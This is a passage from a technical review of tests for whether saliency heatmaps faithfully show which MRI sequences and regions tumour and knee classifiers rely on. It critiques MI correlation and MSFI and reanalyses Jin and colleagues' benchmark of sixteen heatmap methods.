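Researchers added up heatmap scores by sequence before they had a way to check the totals. In *Relevance analysis of MRI sequences for automatic liver tumor segmentation*, Chlebus, Abolmaali and colleagues (2019) trained a 3D network to outline liver tumours from six sequences: T2, plain T1, and T1 at 20, 60 and 120 seconds and 15 minutes after contrast injection. For 20 test patients, they used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to map what had led the network to label voxels as tumour or background. They explained the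 labels of equal numbers of tumour and background voxels so that the much larger background wouldn't dominate, then added up the relevance scores in each sequence.

On average, the 120-second image had the highest total and the 20-second image the lowest. The group expected the 15-minute image to matter most because the reference outlines came from it, but in some patients it didn't have the highest total. They concluded that the network had learned to use all six sequences, because none had a total of zero.

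The study did not test this conclusion by removing anything. A non-zero total shows that the heatmap method assigned some relevance to a sequence, but the output might not change without that sequence. Blanking each sequence in turn would have taken six extra runs per patient. The totals for T2 and the 15-minute image varied the most between patients. Without the blanking runs, it is unclear whether the network used these two sequences differently from patient to patient or the heatmap method was unstable.

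### MI correlation

Jin and colleagues compare the heatmap's totals with the modality Shapley values, which average each sequence's contribution to performance over all subsets of the others. They call the result MI correlation, where MI stands for "modality importance". The tester adds up the positive heatmap scores in each sequence, ranks the sequences by these totals, and measures how well the ranking agrees with the Shapley ranking using Kendall's tau-b:

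$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_H)(N-T_\varphi)}}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs of sequences. $C$ counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. $T_H$ counts the pairs that tie in the heatmap, and $T_\varphi$ counts the pairs that tie in the Shapley values.

Suppose the Shapley values rank the sequences T1C, FLAIR, T2, T1, and the heatmap's totals for them are 500, 100, 20 and 40. Of the six pairs, only T2 and T1 are in the wrong order, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = .67.

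With four sequences and no ties, the score can only be 0, ±1/3, ±2/3 or ±1. With three images, as in the knee scans, it can only be ±1/3 or ±1. High scores are therefore easy to get by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four sequences, one scores 1 and three score 2/3, so a random order has a one in six chance of scoring at least 2/3. With three images, a random order has a one in six chance of a perfect score.

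Averaging over patients helps only if the heatmaps differ between patients. Some methods might favour T1C in every patient simply because it contains the brightest voxels. If the network happens to rely on T1C too, 200 such heatmaps can show excellent average agreement with the network's reliance but provide little more evidence than one.

The score also counts every swapped pair equally. If T1C is first and T2 second in the true ranking, swapping them lowers the score as much as swapping the two least important sequences. In the conference paper by Jin and colleagues, SmoothGrad scored .67 with a standard deviation of .00. Every heatmap apparently had exactly one pair in the wrong order, but readers can't tell from the score which pair it was.

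Ranking discards the size of the differences as well. Suppose a network's reliance on four sequences divides as in the top row:

| | T1C | FLAIR | T2 | T1 | MI correlation | Share misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reliance | .80 | .10 | .06 | .04 | | |
| Heatmap A | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 | 1 | .53 |
| Heatmap B | .78 | .10 | .05 | .07 | .67 | .03 |

Heatmap A gives the sequences almost equal scores but has a perfect correlation. Heatmap B is nearly right, but its correlation is a third of a point lower because of two sequences that hardly matter. The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences from the top row, which is the share of the heatmap's score that would have to move to another sequence to match that row. This measure is more informative for methods whose scores are meant to be contributions to the output, such as those based on Shapley values. The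 size of the totals in a plain gradient map has no such meaning, so the tester may only be able to justify comparing rankings.

The totals can also differ from what a doctor sees. Suppose the brain fills 1.8 million voxels and the heatmap gives each one a score of .01 on FLAIR, which is too faint to notice. Those scores add up to 18,000. A bright rim on T1C with 20,000 voxels at .8 adds up to 16,000, so FLAIR ranks first even though the only visible colour is on T1C.

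### Ties and maps that are the same in every sequence

A heatmap that correctly leaves two unimportant sequences blank gets a perfect score only if the Shapley values of those two sequences also tie. If they differ and the heatmap orders the other five pairs of sequences correctly, the correlation is $5/\sqrt{6\times5}$ = .91.

If a map is identical in all sequences, as with Grad-CAM on stacked sequences, every pair ties, the denominator is zero, and the correlation is undefined. The workshop paper by Jin and colleagues shows such maps as .00 in its overview chart, while the two later papers leave them unscored. A zero ranks these maps above any method with a negative correlation, and leaving them out makes it easy to overlook that they don't show which sequence mattered. It seems best to list them separately as failing this part of the test.

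### A ranking for the model and a heatmap for each patient

Jin and colleagues calculate the Shapley values from accuracy over the whole test set, so each model has one ranking of the sequences. The workshop paper gives the values for five models trained on different portions of the same glioma data. The last row below is the accuracy on complete scans minus the sum of the four values, which must equal the accuracy on blank scans.

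| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | .03 | −.04 | .028 | −.07 | −.01 |
| T1C | .55 | .53 | .012 | .32 | .37 |
| T2 | −.04 | .05 | −.007 | .14 | .13 |
| FLAIR | .16 | .16 | −.005 | .24 | .21 |
| Accuracy, complete scans | .905 | .905 | .824 | .851 | .904 |
| Accuracy, blank scans | .21 | .21 | .80 | .22 | .20 |

Model 3 ranks T1 first and has far smaller values than the others. The workshop paper suggests that this model was badly trained, since its accuracy was the lowest. The last row suggests that the way it classified blank scans also contributed. About 79% of the patients had high-grade tumours, so Model 3 must have classified blank scans as high-grade, while the other four classified them as low-grade. Adding all four sequences could therefore raise its accuracy by only .03, however much it used them.

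Its ranking is also fragile, because its values for T2 and FLAIR differ by only .002, and one changed prediction among about 74 test patients moves the accuracy by .014. A heatmap with the order T1C, FLAIR, T2, T1 would score 1 on Models 2, 4 and 5, .67 on Model 1 and 0 on Model 3. The choice of replacement value seems to have mattered less. The group reports the same ranking and similar values after filling absent sequences with intensities sampled from outside the tumour.

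A ranking that is reliable for the model overall can still be wrong for an individual patient. Suppose the network usually relies on the sequences in the order T1C, FLAIR, T2, T1. One patient's tumour takes up no contrast, and for that patient the network relies on FLAIR first, then T2, T1C and T1. A heatmap that correctly shows this order gets an MI correlation of .33, because two of the six pairs of sequences are reversed relative to the model's overall ranking. A heatmap that repeats the usual order gets 1, although it is wrong for this patient. MI correlation therefore favours methods that give every patient the same order, although a heatmap is meant to explain one prediction.

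### Using Shapley values for each patient

The remedy is to compare each heatmap with the same patient's Shapley values, calculated from the network's confidence in its prediction. Suppose these values are .25 for FLAIR, .10 for T2, .04 for T1C and .01 for T1 in the patient above. The faithful heatmap now scores 1 and the one with the usual order scores .33.

Ren and colleagues show that computing Shapley values for each patient is practical, taking one to two minutes per patient for networks that outline brain tumours. They also grouped patients by their four Shapley values, and for two of the four network types, the groups separated patients with high and low Dice scores. This suggests that reliance on each sequence varies between patients in ways that a single ranking can't represent, although the separation is partly built in, since each patient's values sum to the gain in Dice. They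 displayed Grad-CAM maps beside the Shapley values for one example patient but did not measure how well the two agreed.

When the values come from one patient, small differences can determine the ranking. In the example, T1C and T1 differ by only .03, which may be no larger than the effect of changing the replacement value. A tester can set a minimum difference in advance, such as .05, and count only the pairs that exceed it, which would leave five of the six pairs in the example.

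The same caution applies to a ranking for the whole model. In Chopra and Kurt's network, the confidence intervals for the two most important sequences, FLAIR and T1C, overlap slightly, so it may be wrong to penalize a heatmap that ranks them in the opposite order.

The heatmap totals include only positive scores, but a Shapley value can be negative, as T1's is in Model 4. MI correlation is then higher if the heatmap ranks T1 last, even though the model responded to T1. When Shapley values are computed from the model's confidence, a negative value means that the sequence counted against the predicted class. A heatmap that shows only supporting evidence should therefore leave that sequence blank, but one meant to show everything the network used should not.

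### MSFI

MI correlation says nothing about where in a sequence the scores lie. Jin and colleagues therefore proposed modality-specific feature importance, or MSFI. For each sequence $m$, it uses a mask $L_m$ that marks the region where the important features are. The tester calculates the share of the heatmap's score inside the mask and averages these shares, with each sequence's importance $\varphi_m$ as its weight:

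$$r_m=\frac{\sum_{i\in L_m}S_m(i)}{\sum_i S_m(i)},\qquad \mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m\varphi_m r_m}{\sum_m\varphi_m}$$

$S_m(i)$ is the heatmap's score at voxel $i$ of sequence $m$. The result runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For example:

| Sequence | Importance | Share inside the mask | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1C | .6 | .8 | .48 |
| FLAIR | .3 | .5 | .15 |
| T2 | .1 | .4 | .04 |
| T1 | 0 | .2 | 0 |
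| Sum | 1.0 | | .67 |

The importance values add up to 1, so MSFI is .67.

If the heatmap's totals are 100 for T1C, 50 for FLAIR, 20 for T2 and 5 for T1, their order matches the importance values and the MI correlation is 1. Multiplying every T1 score by 1,000 raises T1's total to 5,000. Three of the six pairs then reverse, and the MI correlation falls to 0. A doctor would now see a heatmap that highlights almost only T1, the one sequence the network doesn't use. MSFI stays at exactly .67, because T1 has a weight of zero.

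Giving T1 a positive weight wouldn't help. The share $r_m$ divides a sequence's score inside the mask by that sequence's own total, so scaling the whole sequence doesn't change $r_m$. A heatmap with a single faint voxel on T1C gets full credit for T1C if that voxel lies inside the tumour.

The conference paper states that a higher MSFI means a heatmap is better at highlighting the important sequences and the features within them. The calculation supports only the claim about features. MSFI measures how well the scores are placed within each sequence and gives more weight to the sequences the network relies on, but it does not measure whether the heatmap highlights those sequences more strongly.

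One way to make it do so is to divide by the total for the whole heatmap:

$$\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\sum_{i\in L_m}S_m(i)}{\varphi_{\max}\sum_m\sum_i S_m(i)}$$

Here $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest importance value. This version gives .54 for the original heatmap and .02 after the change to T1. But a heatmap scores highest by putting all its saliency on the most important sequence, even if the network also uses others. Reporting MSFI beside a separate comparison of the sequence totals is simpler and shows which kind of error the heatmap makes.

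### Where the weights come from

Shapley values can be negative, so Jin and colleagues first rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and the rescaling method affects the result. An illustration in the workshop paper gives weights of .12 for T1, 1 for T1C, 0 for T2 and .79 for FLAIR. These match the result of subtracting the lowest of the first model's four values from each and dividing by the range.

This method always gives the least important sequence a weight of zero, even if the network relies on it heavily. Values of .30, .28, .26 and .25 would become 1, .6, .2 and 0, so a heatmap could highlight any part of the fourth sequence without affecting its MSFI. The tester could avoid this by setting only negative values to zero, or by using absolute values to include sequences that count against the prediction.

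The weights in that illustration also come from a different kind of Shapley value. For MSFI on real patients, the workshop and conference papers blanked only the tumour region of each sequence, not the whole image. In Model 1, this lowered T1C's value from .55 to .22 but left FLAIR's almost unchanged, at .17 instead of .16. With the whole-sequence values, FLAIR's rescaled weight would have been only .34. T1C's value may have fallen because the network also used tissue outside the tumour, or because blanking a whole image disrupts the network more than blanking a small part of it. Tumour-only values match a tumour mask better, but they can't measure reliance on anything outside the tumour.

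### When MSFI measures faithfulness

The same formula can measure either plausibility or faithfulness, depending on the mask. If an expert has outlined the tumour, MSFI mainly measures plausibility, because only the weights come from the network. If a network relied on the edge left by skull-stripping, as in the Alzheimer's study by Tinauer and colleagues, a faithful heatmap would get a low MSFI, while a heatmap that wrongly highlighted diseased tissue would get a high score.

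MSFI measures faithfulness if the mask marks what the network is known to use. This requires images in which the experimenter controls the evidence, such as Jin and colleagues' images with artificial tumours. Even then, the problem with scale remains. Only T1C mattered in those images, so it had a weight of 1 and the other three sequences had 0. MSFI was therefore the share of T1C's score inside the tumour, however strongly the heatmap highlighted the other sequences.

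### Feature portion and intersection over union

Feature portion (FP) is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the mask, with no weighting by sequence. In the worked example, 114 of the heatmap's 175 points are inside, so FP is .65. After the change to T1 it drops to .22, but only because too little of T1's score was inside the mask. If 90% of it had been inside, FP would have risen to .89, although the heatmap would still have highlighted the wrong sequence.

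Intersection over union (IoU) compares the heatmap's highlighted area with the mask. The tester chooses a threshold to decide which voxels count as highlighted, then divides the number of voxels in both the highlighted area and the mask by the number in either. Suppose a tumour has 10,000 voxels and the heatmap highlights 2,000 of them and nothing else. FP is 1, but IoU is .20. If the network used only the tumour's rim, a correct map would have a low IoU because it leaves out the rest of the tumour.

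Jin and colleagues rejected IoU for a related reason. IoU penalises every unhighlighted voxel in the mask, so it needs exact outlines, whereas FP and MSFI also work with rough ones. For the knee scans, they used boxes around the whole meniscus rather than the tear.

However, rough masks make high scores easier to reach. A heatmap that spreads its score evenly gets an MSFI equal to the mask's share of the image, which is .02 for a tumour filling 2% of the scan and .20 for a box filling 20%. MSFI therefore still depends on mask size, though the conference paper argues that it does so less than IoU. A tester should report this chance level, or the score of a shifted copy of the heatmap, beside the result.

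Weighting the sequences seems to have made little difference. In the conference paper, MSFI had a correlation of .96 with FP and .55 with IoU. In the later article, Jin and colleagues chose MSFI over FP because it agreed better with neurosurgeons' ratings, but the correlations with those ratings were .59 for MSFI and .57 for FP. With 55 data points, a difference of .02 is far too small to favour either measure. MSFI and FP may have matched so closely partly because all four sequences used the same tumour outline.

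### Later use

MI correlation and MSFI seem to be little used outside the group that proposed them, and published uses by others from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find. Some recent work measures similar things separately. *LEMON* (2026) explains models that combine an image, text and vital signs by fitting a simpler model whose weights show the importance of each feature. A modality's share is the sum of its features' absolute weights divided by the same sum over all features, so evidence against a prediction counts as much as evidence for it.

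For the image, *LEMON* compares the average positive score inside ellipses drawn by radiologists with the average outside. It expresses the difference in standard deviations from a baseline, apparently made by shifting the map. Because this result is separate from the image's share, a well-placed highlight can't hide a wrong share, as it can in MSFI. But the shares come from the explanation itself, like the relevance totals in the liver study, so a tester would still have to compare them with the effect of removing each modality from the original model.

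## What the tests found for sixteen heatmap methods in brain and knee MRI

The longer article by Jin and colleagues, in the 2023 volume of *Medical Image Analysis*, seems to be the fullest published use of these tests on scans made of several images. It covers sixteen heatmap methods and two diagnostic tasks, and adds an experiment with artificial tumours. All its networks are convolutional and small by current standards, so the scores may not hold for today's models.

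### Two tasks with five networks each

In the brain task, the networks distinguished lower-grade from high-grade gliomas. Jin and colleagues took the scans from BraTS 2020, a public collection, and used 65% of the patients for training, 15% for validation and 20% for testing. Each network had six three-dimensional convolutional layers and received the four MRI sequences as stacked channels. They trained five networks on the same patients, changing only the random seed. On average, the networks classified 89.5% of the test patients correctly, compared with about 79% for always answering "high-grade".

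In the knee task, the networks had to detect tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage that cushions the joint, on scans from the public MRNet collection. The three images show the knee from different directions, and each had its own branch in the network. The design came from the third-placed entry in a competition on the same data. The five knee networks had an average AUC of .84 on the validation patients but only .79 on the test patients.

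### Removal scores

The table gives each method's average ΔAUPC over the five networks, with the standard deviation. A score of zero means the method did no better than random removal. A dash marks the four methods the group left out of the knee task.

| Method | Glioma | Knee | Seconds per glioma heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | .53 ± .09 | −.04 ± .03 | 2.1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | .53 ± .09 | – | 2.8 |
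| LIME | .51 ± .08 | .00 ± .04 | 449 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | .51 ± .10 | .00 ± .04 | 2,205 |
| SmoothGrad | .48 ± .08 | −.05 ± .03 | 14.4 |
| Deconvolution | .38 ± .14 | −.04 ± .04 | 2.1 |
| Feature Ablation | .34 ± .11 | −.02 ± .04 | 82 |
| Kernel SHAP | .31 ± .10 | .00 ± .03 | 243 |
| Grad-CAM | .22 ± .16 | – | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | .21 ± .08 | −.01 ± .02 | 1,713 |
| Integrated Gradients | .18 ± .12 | −.04 ± .02 | 67 |
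| Gradient SHAP | .18 ± .12 | −.02 ± .03 | 7.8 |
| DeepLIFT | .16 ± .10 | – | 4.6 |
| Input×Gradient | .16 ± .11 | −.05 ± .03 | 2.1 |
| Gradient | .09 ± .02 | −.05 ± .02 | 2.2 |
| Feature Permutation | −.03 ± .08 | – | 10.1 |

The five methods with the best glioma scores were consistent across networks, and highlighted features that all five networks depended on. None of five values can lie more than two standard deviations from their average, so Guided Backpropagation must have scored at least about .35 in every network. The same calculation gives at least .31 for each of the other four methods.

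Jin and colleagues plot the removal curves for one of these networks. With Shapley Value Sampling, the area under the curve was .87 for the shuffled order and .18 for the heatmap's order, so accuracy under the heatmap's order must have dropped sharply almost at once and stayed low. Only about 21% of the patients had lower-grade tumours, so an average accuracy of .18 means the network misclassified nearly all the high-grade cases and some of the lower-grade ones.

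For Feature Permutation on the same network, the shuffled order had an area of .74, compared with .87 for the other map's shuffled order. These areas should have been about equal if the program had removed exactly the same share of voxels from both maps. It probably removed voxels by score threshold, so each heatmap needed its own shuffled copy, and the raw areas of different methods are not comparable.

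Part of the lead over random removal could come from separating the brain from the air around it. Input×Gradient offers a rough check because it multiplies each gradient by the voxel's intensity, which gives zero importance to air with zero intensity. It scored only .16, so separating brain from air probably explains a small part of the .53. Scoring a plain outline of the brain would have tested this directly.

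On the knee scans, no method beat its shuffled copy on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that the methods did not differ from random heatmaps, but some were slightly worse. Gradient averaged −.05 with a standard deviation of .02, so its score must have been negative or very close to zero in all five networks. Some methods may have done worse because removing features in the heatmap's order concentrated the damage in a few areas, while removing them in the shuffled order scattered holes over the whole knee.

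The group also tested whether the methods that did well on gliomas did well on knees. Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings was .24 (*p* = .31), so there was no clear relationship. However, the twelve knee scores span only .05, and a method's score often varied by almost that much between networks. The knee ranking is so unreliable that it was unlikely to match any other, so the result is weak evidence on whether rankings carry over between tasks.

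### The cost of a heatmap

Guided Backpropagation and LIME had almost the same glioma score, but Guided Backpropagation takes two seconds per heatmap and LIME takes seven and a half minutes. Generating all the heatmaps for an evaluation with about 74 test patients and five networks would take one machine 13 minutes with Guided Backpropagation, nearly two days with LIME and more than nine days with Shapley Value Sampling. The group timed the methods on a computer with one graphics card and eight processor cores, and on a cluster with similar hardware.

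Some of these times depend heavily on the settings and the size of the scan. Occlusion took 29 minutes on a glioma scan, 11 minutes on a knee scan and 27 seconds on a two-dimensional slice with an artificial tumour. A larger window or larger steps would make Occlusion faster but its heatmap coarser. Shapley Value Sampling averaged at least 26 minutes in each of the three experiments, which is too slow for a doctor waiting at a screen, though a hospital could compute the heatmap overnight.

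### Which sequences the heatmaps favoured

The next table gives the MI correlations, which compare the ranking of the modalities by heatmap total with their ranking by Shapley value. The last column is from the experiment with artificial tumours, described below. Three methods have no MI correlation on the glioma scans because they gave all four sequences the same map.

| Method | MI correlation, glioma | MI correlation, knee | MSFI, artificial tumours |
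|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | .72 ± .24 | −.43 ± .57 | .03 ± .02 |
| Gradient SHAP | .64 ± .31 | −.29 ± .54 | .22 ± .19 |
| Input×Gradient | .64 ± .29 | −.35 ± .55 | .23 ± .14 |
| Integrated Gradients | .63 ± .31 | .24 ± .64 | .22 ± .19 |
| DeepLIFT | .60 ± .33 | – | .22 ± .23 |
| Feature Ablation | .60 ± .43 | .05 ± .64 | .19 ± .23 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | .59 ± .37 | .35 ± .50 | .10 ± .10 |
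| Occlusion | .58 ± .45 | −.32 ± .54 | .22 ± .25 |
| Guided Backpropagation | .57 ± .21 | −.44 ± .53 | .49 ± .21 |
| LIME | .57 ± .42 | .35 ± .58 | .05 ± .07 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | .56 ± .23 | – | .42 ± .29 |
| Gradient | .49 ± .41 | −.52 ± .51 | .19 ± .13 |
| Deconvolution | .46 ± .28 | −.47 ± .51 | .04 ± .02 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | .33 ± .58 | .08 ± .08 |
| Feature Permutation | – | – | .08 ± .07 |
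| Grad-CAM | – | – | .02 ± .02 |

An MI correlation of .60 on four sequences means that, on average, 1.2 of the six pairs were in the wrong order. Most methods scored close to .60 on the glioma scans, and only SmoothGrad was significantly better than the rest (*p* < .01). The significance test pooled results from all five networks on the same patients. Those results are not independent, so the *p*-value is probably too small.

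Ranking the sequences in the same order for every network can match a correlation of about .6. In the conference paper, Jin and colleagues used the five networks whose Shapley values the workshop paper lists. A heatmap that always ranked the sequences T1C, FLAIR, T2, T1 would have averaged .73 on those networks, with a standard deviation of .39. Eight of the thirteen methods with a score did worse. Integrated Gradients and Deconvolution also scored .73 ± .39, so they may have ranked the sequences in this order for every network.

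Most radiologists could guess that T1C and FLAIR matter most for grading a glioma. A heatmap method therefore needs a higher MI correlation than a fixed ranking based on that guess before the correlation counts as evidence that the method detects what a particular network uses.

On the knee scans, seven of the twelve methods had clearly negative correlations. Gradient's −.52 means that, on average, more than two of the three pairs of views were in the wrong order. Random errors would average out to zero, so something must have pushed these methods towards the wrong views. A view's heatmap total also depends on the number and brightness of its voxels, and either could be the cause. The reference ranking may be fragile too. The networks' AUC was only .29 above chance, so the three Shapley values add up to about .29, and small differences may decide their order.

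LIME, Shapley Value Sampling and Kernel SHAP did significantly better than the other methods on knee MRI, with correlations of .33 to .35. All three are perturbation methods, which may have helped them because the reference is also produced by blanking whole views. But Feature Ablation is a perturbation method too, and it scored only .05.

As with the removal scores, the glioma ranking did not predict the knee ranking (tau-b = .13, *p* = .65). SmoothGrad was the best method for gliomas and among the worst for knees.

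### Artificial tumours with a known answer

Jin and colleagues also made brain slices in which they controlled the evidence. They used a generative network to draw round tumours for lower-grade and irregular tumours for high-grade, with a mask of each tumour.

On T1C, the tumour's shape always matched the label. On FLAIR it matched in 70% of cases, and T1 and T2 contained no information about the grade. The group then took a two-dimensional network that others had pretrained on different images and trained it on all four sequences. It classified 95.7% of the test slices correctly.

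The network could have learned to use the reliable T1C shape, the less reliable FLAIR shape or both. To find out, the group made two test sets in which the two sequences always disagreed. In the first, the T1C shape matched the label and the FLAIR shape did not, so a high-grade case had an irregular tumour on T1C and a round one on FLAIR. The second set reversed this. The network's accuracy was .99 on the first set and 0 on the second, so it followed T1C when the sequences conflicted. The group therefore set the importance of T1C to 1 and that of the other sequences to 0.

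The network could have used FLAIR and still produced these accuracies. Suppose an irregular shape counts as +1 and a round shape as −1, and the network adds three times the T1C value to the FLAIR value. When the two disagree, the sum is +2 or −2 and always has the sign of T1C, so the accuracies would still be about 1 and 0, even though FLAIR supplied a quarter of the weight. The second test set adds little to the first, because it contains the same kind of conflict with the labels reversed.

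With these importance values, MSFI is the share of the heatmap's T1C score that lies inside the tumour. Guided Backpropagation had the highest average at .49, significantly ahead of the others, and Guided Grad-CAM followed at .42. The next seven methods scored between .19 and .23, and the last seven scored .10 or less. The last seven include LIME, Shapley Value Sampling and SmoothGrad, which were among the five best in the glioma removal test.

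Some of these low scores may understate how faithful the heatmaps are. To tell a round tumour from an irregular one, a network has to find the tumour's edge, so the healthy tissue just outside it is also evidence. A faithful heatmap could highlight both sides of the edge, and MSFI would count the outer side as an error. The group also left the surrounding brain out of the two conflict sets. Accuracy was higher on the first of them (.99) than on the complete slices (.957), so the surrounding brain may have affected the network's output. If it did, a faithful heatmap should assign it some importance.

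*Feature salience* (2026) also warns that lesions inserted into medical images, such as artificial tumours, may inflate the scores of heatmap methods if the lesions stand out visually. A method that highlights strong edges would find such a tumour even if the network didn't use it. This could have raised Guided Backpropagation's score, since its maps often look like outlines of the objects in an image.

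A method's success with artificial tumours did not predict its success with real patients. Results on the artificial task had a tau-b of −.05 with the glioma removal scores (*p* = .82) and .08 with the glioma MI correlations (*p* = .77). The artificial task used a different kind of network and two-dimensional slices, and it measured placement on only one sequence. Any of these differences could explain the lack of agreement, so the result does not show that artificial images are useless for choosing a method. Testing the same network design on artificial and real tumours would be more informative.

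### The same glioma task in the conference paper

The conference paper used the same collection of scans and the same type of 3D network, but six methods had much lower removal scores:

| Method | Conference paper | Later article |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | .21 ± .24 | .53 ± .09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | .26 ± .25 | .53 ± .09 |
| Deconvolution | .11 ± .21 | .38 ± .14 |
| SmoothGrad | .29 ± .25 | .48 ± .08 |
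| Shapley Value Sampling | .35 ± .04 | .51 ± .10 |
| LIME | .37 ± .08 | .51 ± .08 |

The other ten methods changed by .08 or less; Integrated Gradients, for example, went from .17 to .18. Guided Backpropagation rose from seventh place to joint first. Across all sixteen methods, tau-b between the two sets of published averages is about .48, so the rankings agreed only moderately even though the same group ran both evaluations on the same task.

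The most obvious difference is that the five networks in the conference paper came from cross-validation, whereas those in the later article differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy was 87.8% in the conference paper and 89.5% in the later article, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 2.0 percentage points.

The first four methods in the table had very large spreads in the conference paper. Guided Backpropagation's average of .21 and standard deviation of .24 could come, for example, from scores of .50 on two networks and .02 on the other three, so the method may work well on some networks and hardly at all on others. The five later networks were trained on data from the same patients, so they may resemble one another, and all five may happen to suit this method. If so, the later standard deviation of .09 greatly understates how much the score would vary with new training data.

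This can't be the whole explanation, because Shapley Value Sampling and LIME also improved and had small spreads both times. Shapley Value Sampling must have scored at least .27 on every network in the conference paper, so a few bad networks did not pull its average down. The test patients changed, and the baseline may also have changed. The conference paper describes the baseline only as random ablation, whereas the later article specifies a shuffled copy of each heatmap. The published results are not enough to separate these causes. Running the later procedure on the five earlier networks would show how much of the change came from the procedure.

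One of the five earlier networks classified blank scans as high-grade, which should have limited how far its accuracy could fall. But Shapley Value Sampling scored consistently high, which shows that this limit did not hold. A half-blank scan can mislead a network more than a fully blank one, so accuracy can drop well below its final level before every feature is removed.

### Whether all sixteen methods failed

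In the discussion section of their later article, Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was truthful on both tasks. A poster about the study puts this more bluntly, as "All algorithms failed". They are more cautious in the article's results section, where they note that no benchmark exists for these scores and that the standard may depend on the task and its clinical importance.

A method had to do well on both the brain and knee tasks to pass. None beat random removal on the knee task, so every method failed regardless of its brain results. Even a good heatmap might not have passed the knee test.

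The knee networks were weaker, so their AUC could fall only from .79 to about .5. The published curves allow a rough correction for this. For one knee network, LIME had the highest score, with areas of .75 for the shuffled order and .70 for the heatmap's order. A perfect heatmap could have lowered the area to about .50, so LIME achieved .05 of a possible .25, or 20%. For the glioma network described earlier, Shapley Value Sampling achieved .68 of a possible .66 or so, assuming an accuracy of .21 on blank scans. The smaller range explains part of the gap between the two tasks, but a large gap remains.

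The replacement value is another possible cause, since the group used zero on the brain scans and each image's mean on the knee scans. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, black patches disrupted the network so quickly that even the best heatmaps barely beat random removal. The knee networks had the opposite problem, as random removal disrupted them little, lowering the average AUC only from about .79 to between .70 and .75. A network could have recognised a tear even without the highest-ranked voxels if the tear was visible in more than one view or on several neighbouring slices.

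The group could have checked this using the boxes they had drawn around the meniscus in every test scan for another part of the study. Replacing only the voxels inside these boxes would have shown how far the AUC falls when the most obvious evidence is removed. A fall to .5 would mean that a good heatmap could have passed the test and that the sixteen methods really did fail. If the AUC barely changed, either the networks were using other evidence or the test could not detect a good heatmap.

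"Failed" seems too strong for the results on the glioma scans. Five methods beat random removal by a wide margin in every network, and Guided Backpropagation also had a positive MI correlation and the best score on artificial tumours. But these results don't establish that any of the methods is good enough for patients. Guided Backpropagation scored .21 in the conference paper, its MI correlation was no better than a fixed order might achieve, and about half of its T1C score fell outside the artificial tumours. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that none of the sixteen methods has been shown to be reliable enough for a doctor to use without testing it on the network in question.

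### Whether rankings transfer in newer benchmarks

A hospital could choose its heatmap method from a published table if the best method were the same for every network. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested eleven methods on photographs and on ten sets of medical images from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised images. They used three networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. They included only networks with an AUC of at least .80 and only images that the network classified correctly. The knee networks of Jin and colleagues had an average test AUC of .79, just below this cut-off.

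Kowsar and colleagues found that no method was best throughout. In their overall ranking, SmoothGrad came first for ResNet-50 and eleventh for ViT-Base. That ranking is hard to interpret because it combines deletion and insertion with other measures, including how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Two of the six measures also have identical values in the detailed tables, so the ranking effectively counts the same result twice.

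The deletion scores alone are closer to the removal test. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score on three of the ten medical datasets and the worst on five. One of the three was breast ultrasound, where its deletion area was .411 and the next best was .724. But its insertion area on that dataset was the worst, at .474, while every other method reached at least .769. The network's confidence was low both when the program removed the highlighted region and when it showed only that region. The network may have reacted more to the large, compact gaps in the image than to the loss of the evidence in them, but there is no way to tell without comparing against a random removal order with regions of the same shape.

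Kowsar and colleagues emphasise how much the rankings change, but their deletion areas also show where rankings carry over. For several pairs of experiments, the table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the eleven methods' published deletion areas. Three of the datasets contain CT slices of the same abdominal organs, taken in different directions.

| Experiments compared | Rank correlation |
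|---|---|
| Coronal and sagittal CT, both with ResNet-50 | .86 |
| Axial and coronal CT, both with ResNet-50 | .74 |
| Axial and sagittal CT, both with ResNet-50 | .65 |
| Coronal CT with ResNet-50 and with ViT-Base | .46 |
| Coronal CT and breast ultrasound, both with ResNet-50 | .21 |
| Coronal CT and microscope slides of tissue, both with ResNet-50 | −.21 |

Each of these correlations is imprecise because it is based on only eleven methods, but the pattern is plausible. Rankings carry over fairly well between similar images when the type of network is the same, less well to another type of network, and hardly at all to a different kind of image. The glioma and knee tasks differed in anatomy, network design, performance measure and replacement value, so a weak correlation between them is unsurprising.

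In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen heatmap methods on eight types of network, using 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rank correlation between two networks averaged .35 (95% confidence interval .21–.48), and it was .17 between ResNet-50 and the network least like it. The ranking measures whether a heatmap points at the object, not whether it is faithful to the model. The order also changed when they replaced the box with the object's exact outline, so the measure may cause part of the disagreement between networks.

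On brain tumour MRI, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared six newer networks. Different heatmap methods produced very different maps for the same network, so they can't all have been faithful in the strict sense. The maps rarely peaked on the tumour, and those for transformers concentrated on the border of the image. But images of only the background retained most of the information about the diagnosis, so a map that highlighted the border may have been faithful to the network. Only a removal test could show whether it was.

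Guided Backpropagation, the leading method in the glioma study, may be no different from the plain gradient on newer networks. The two methods differ only in how they treat ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, and standard vision transformers use a smoother function instead. In the photograph tests by Kowsar and colleagues, the two methods had identical deletion and insertion areas on both transformers, although their removal scores on the glioma networks were .53 and .09.

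## Evidence that convincing heatmaps can misreport the model

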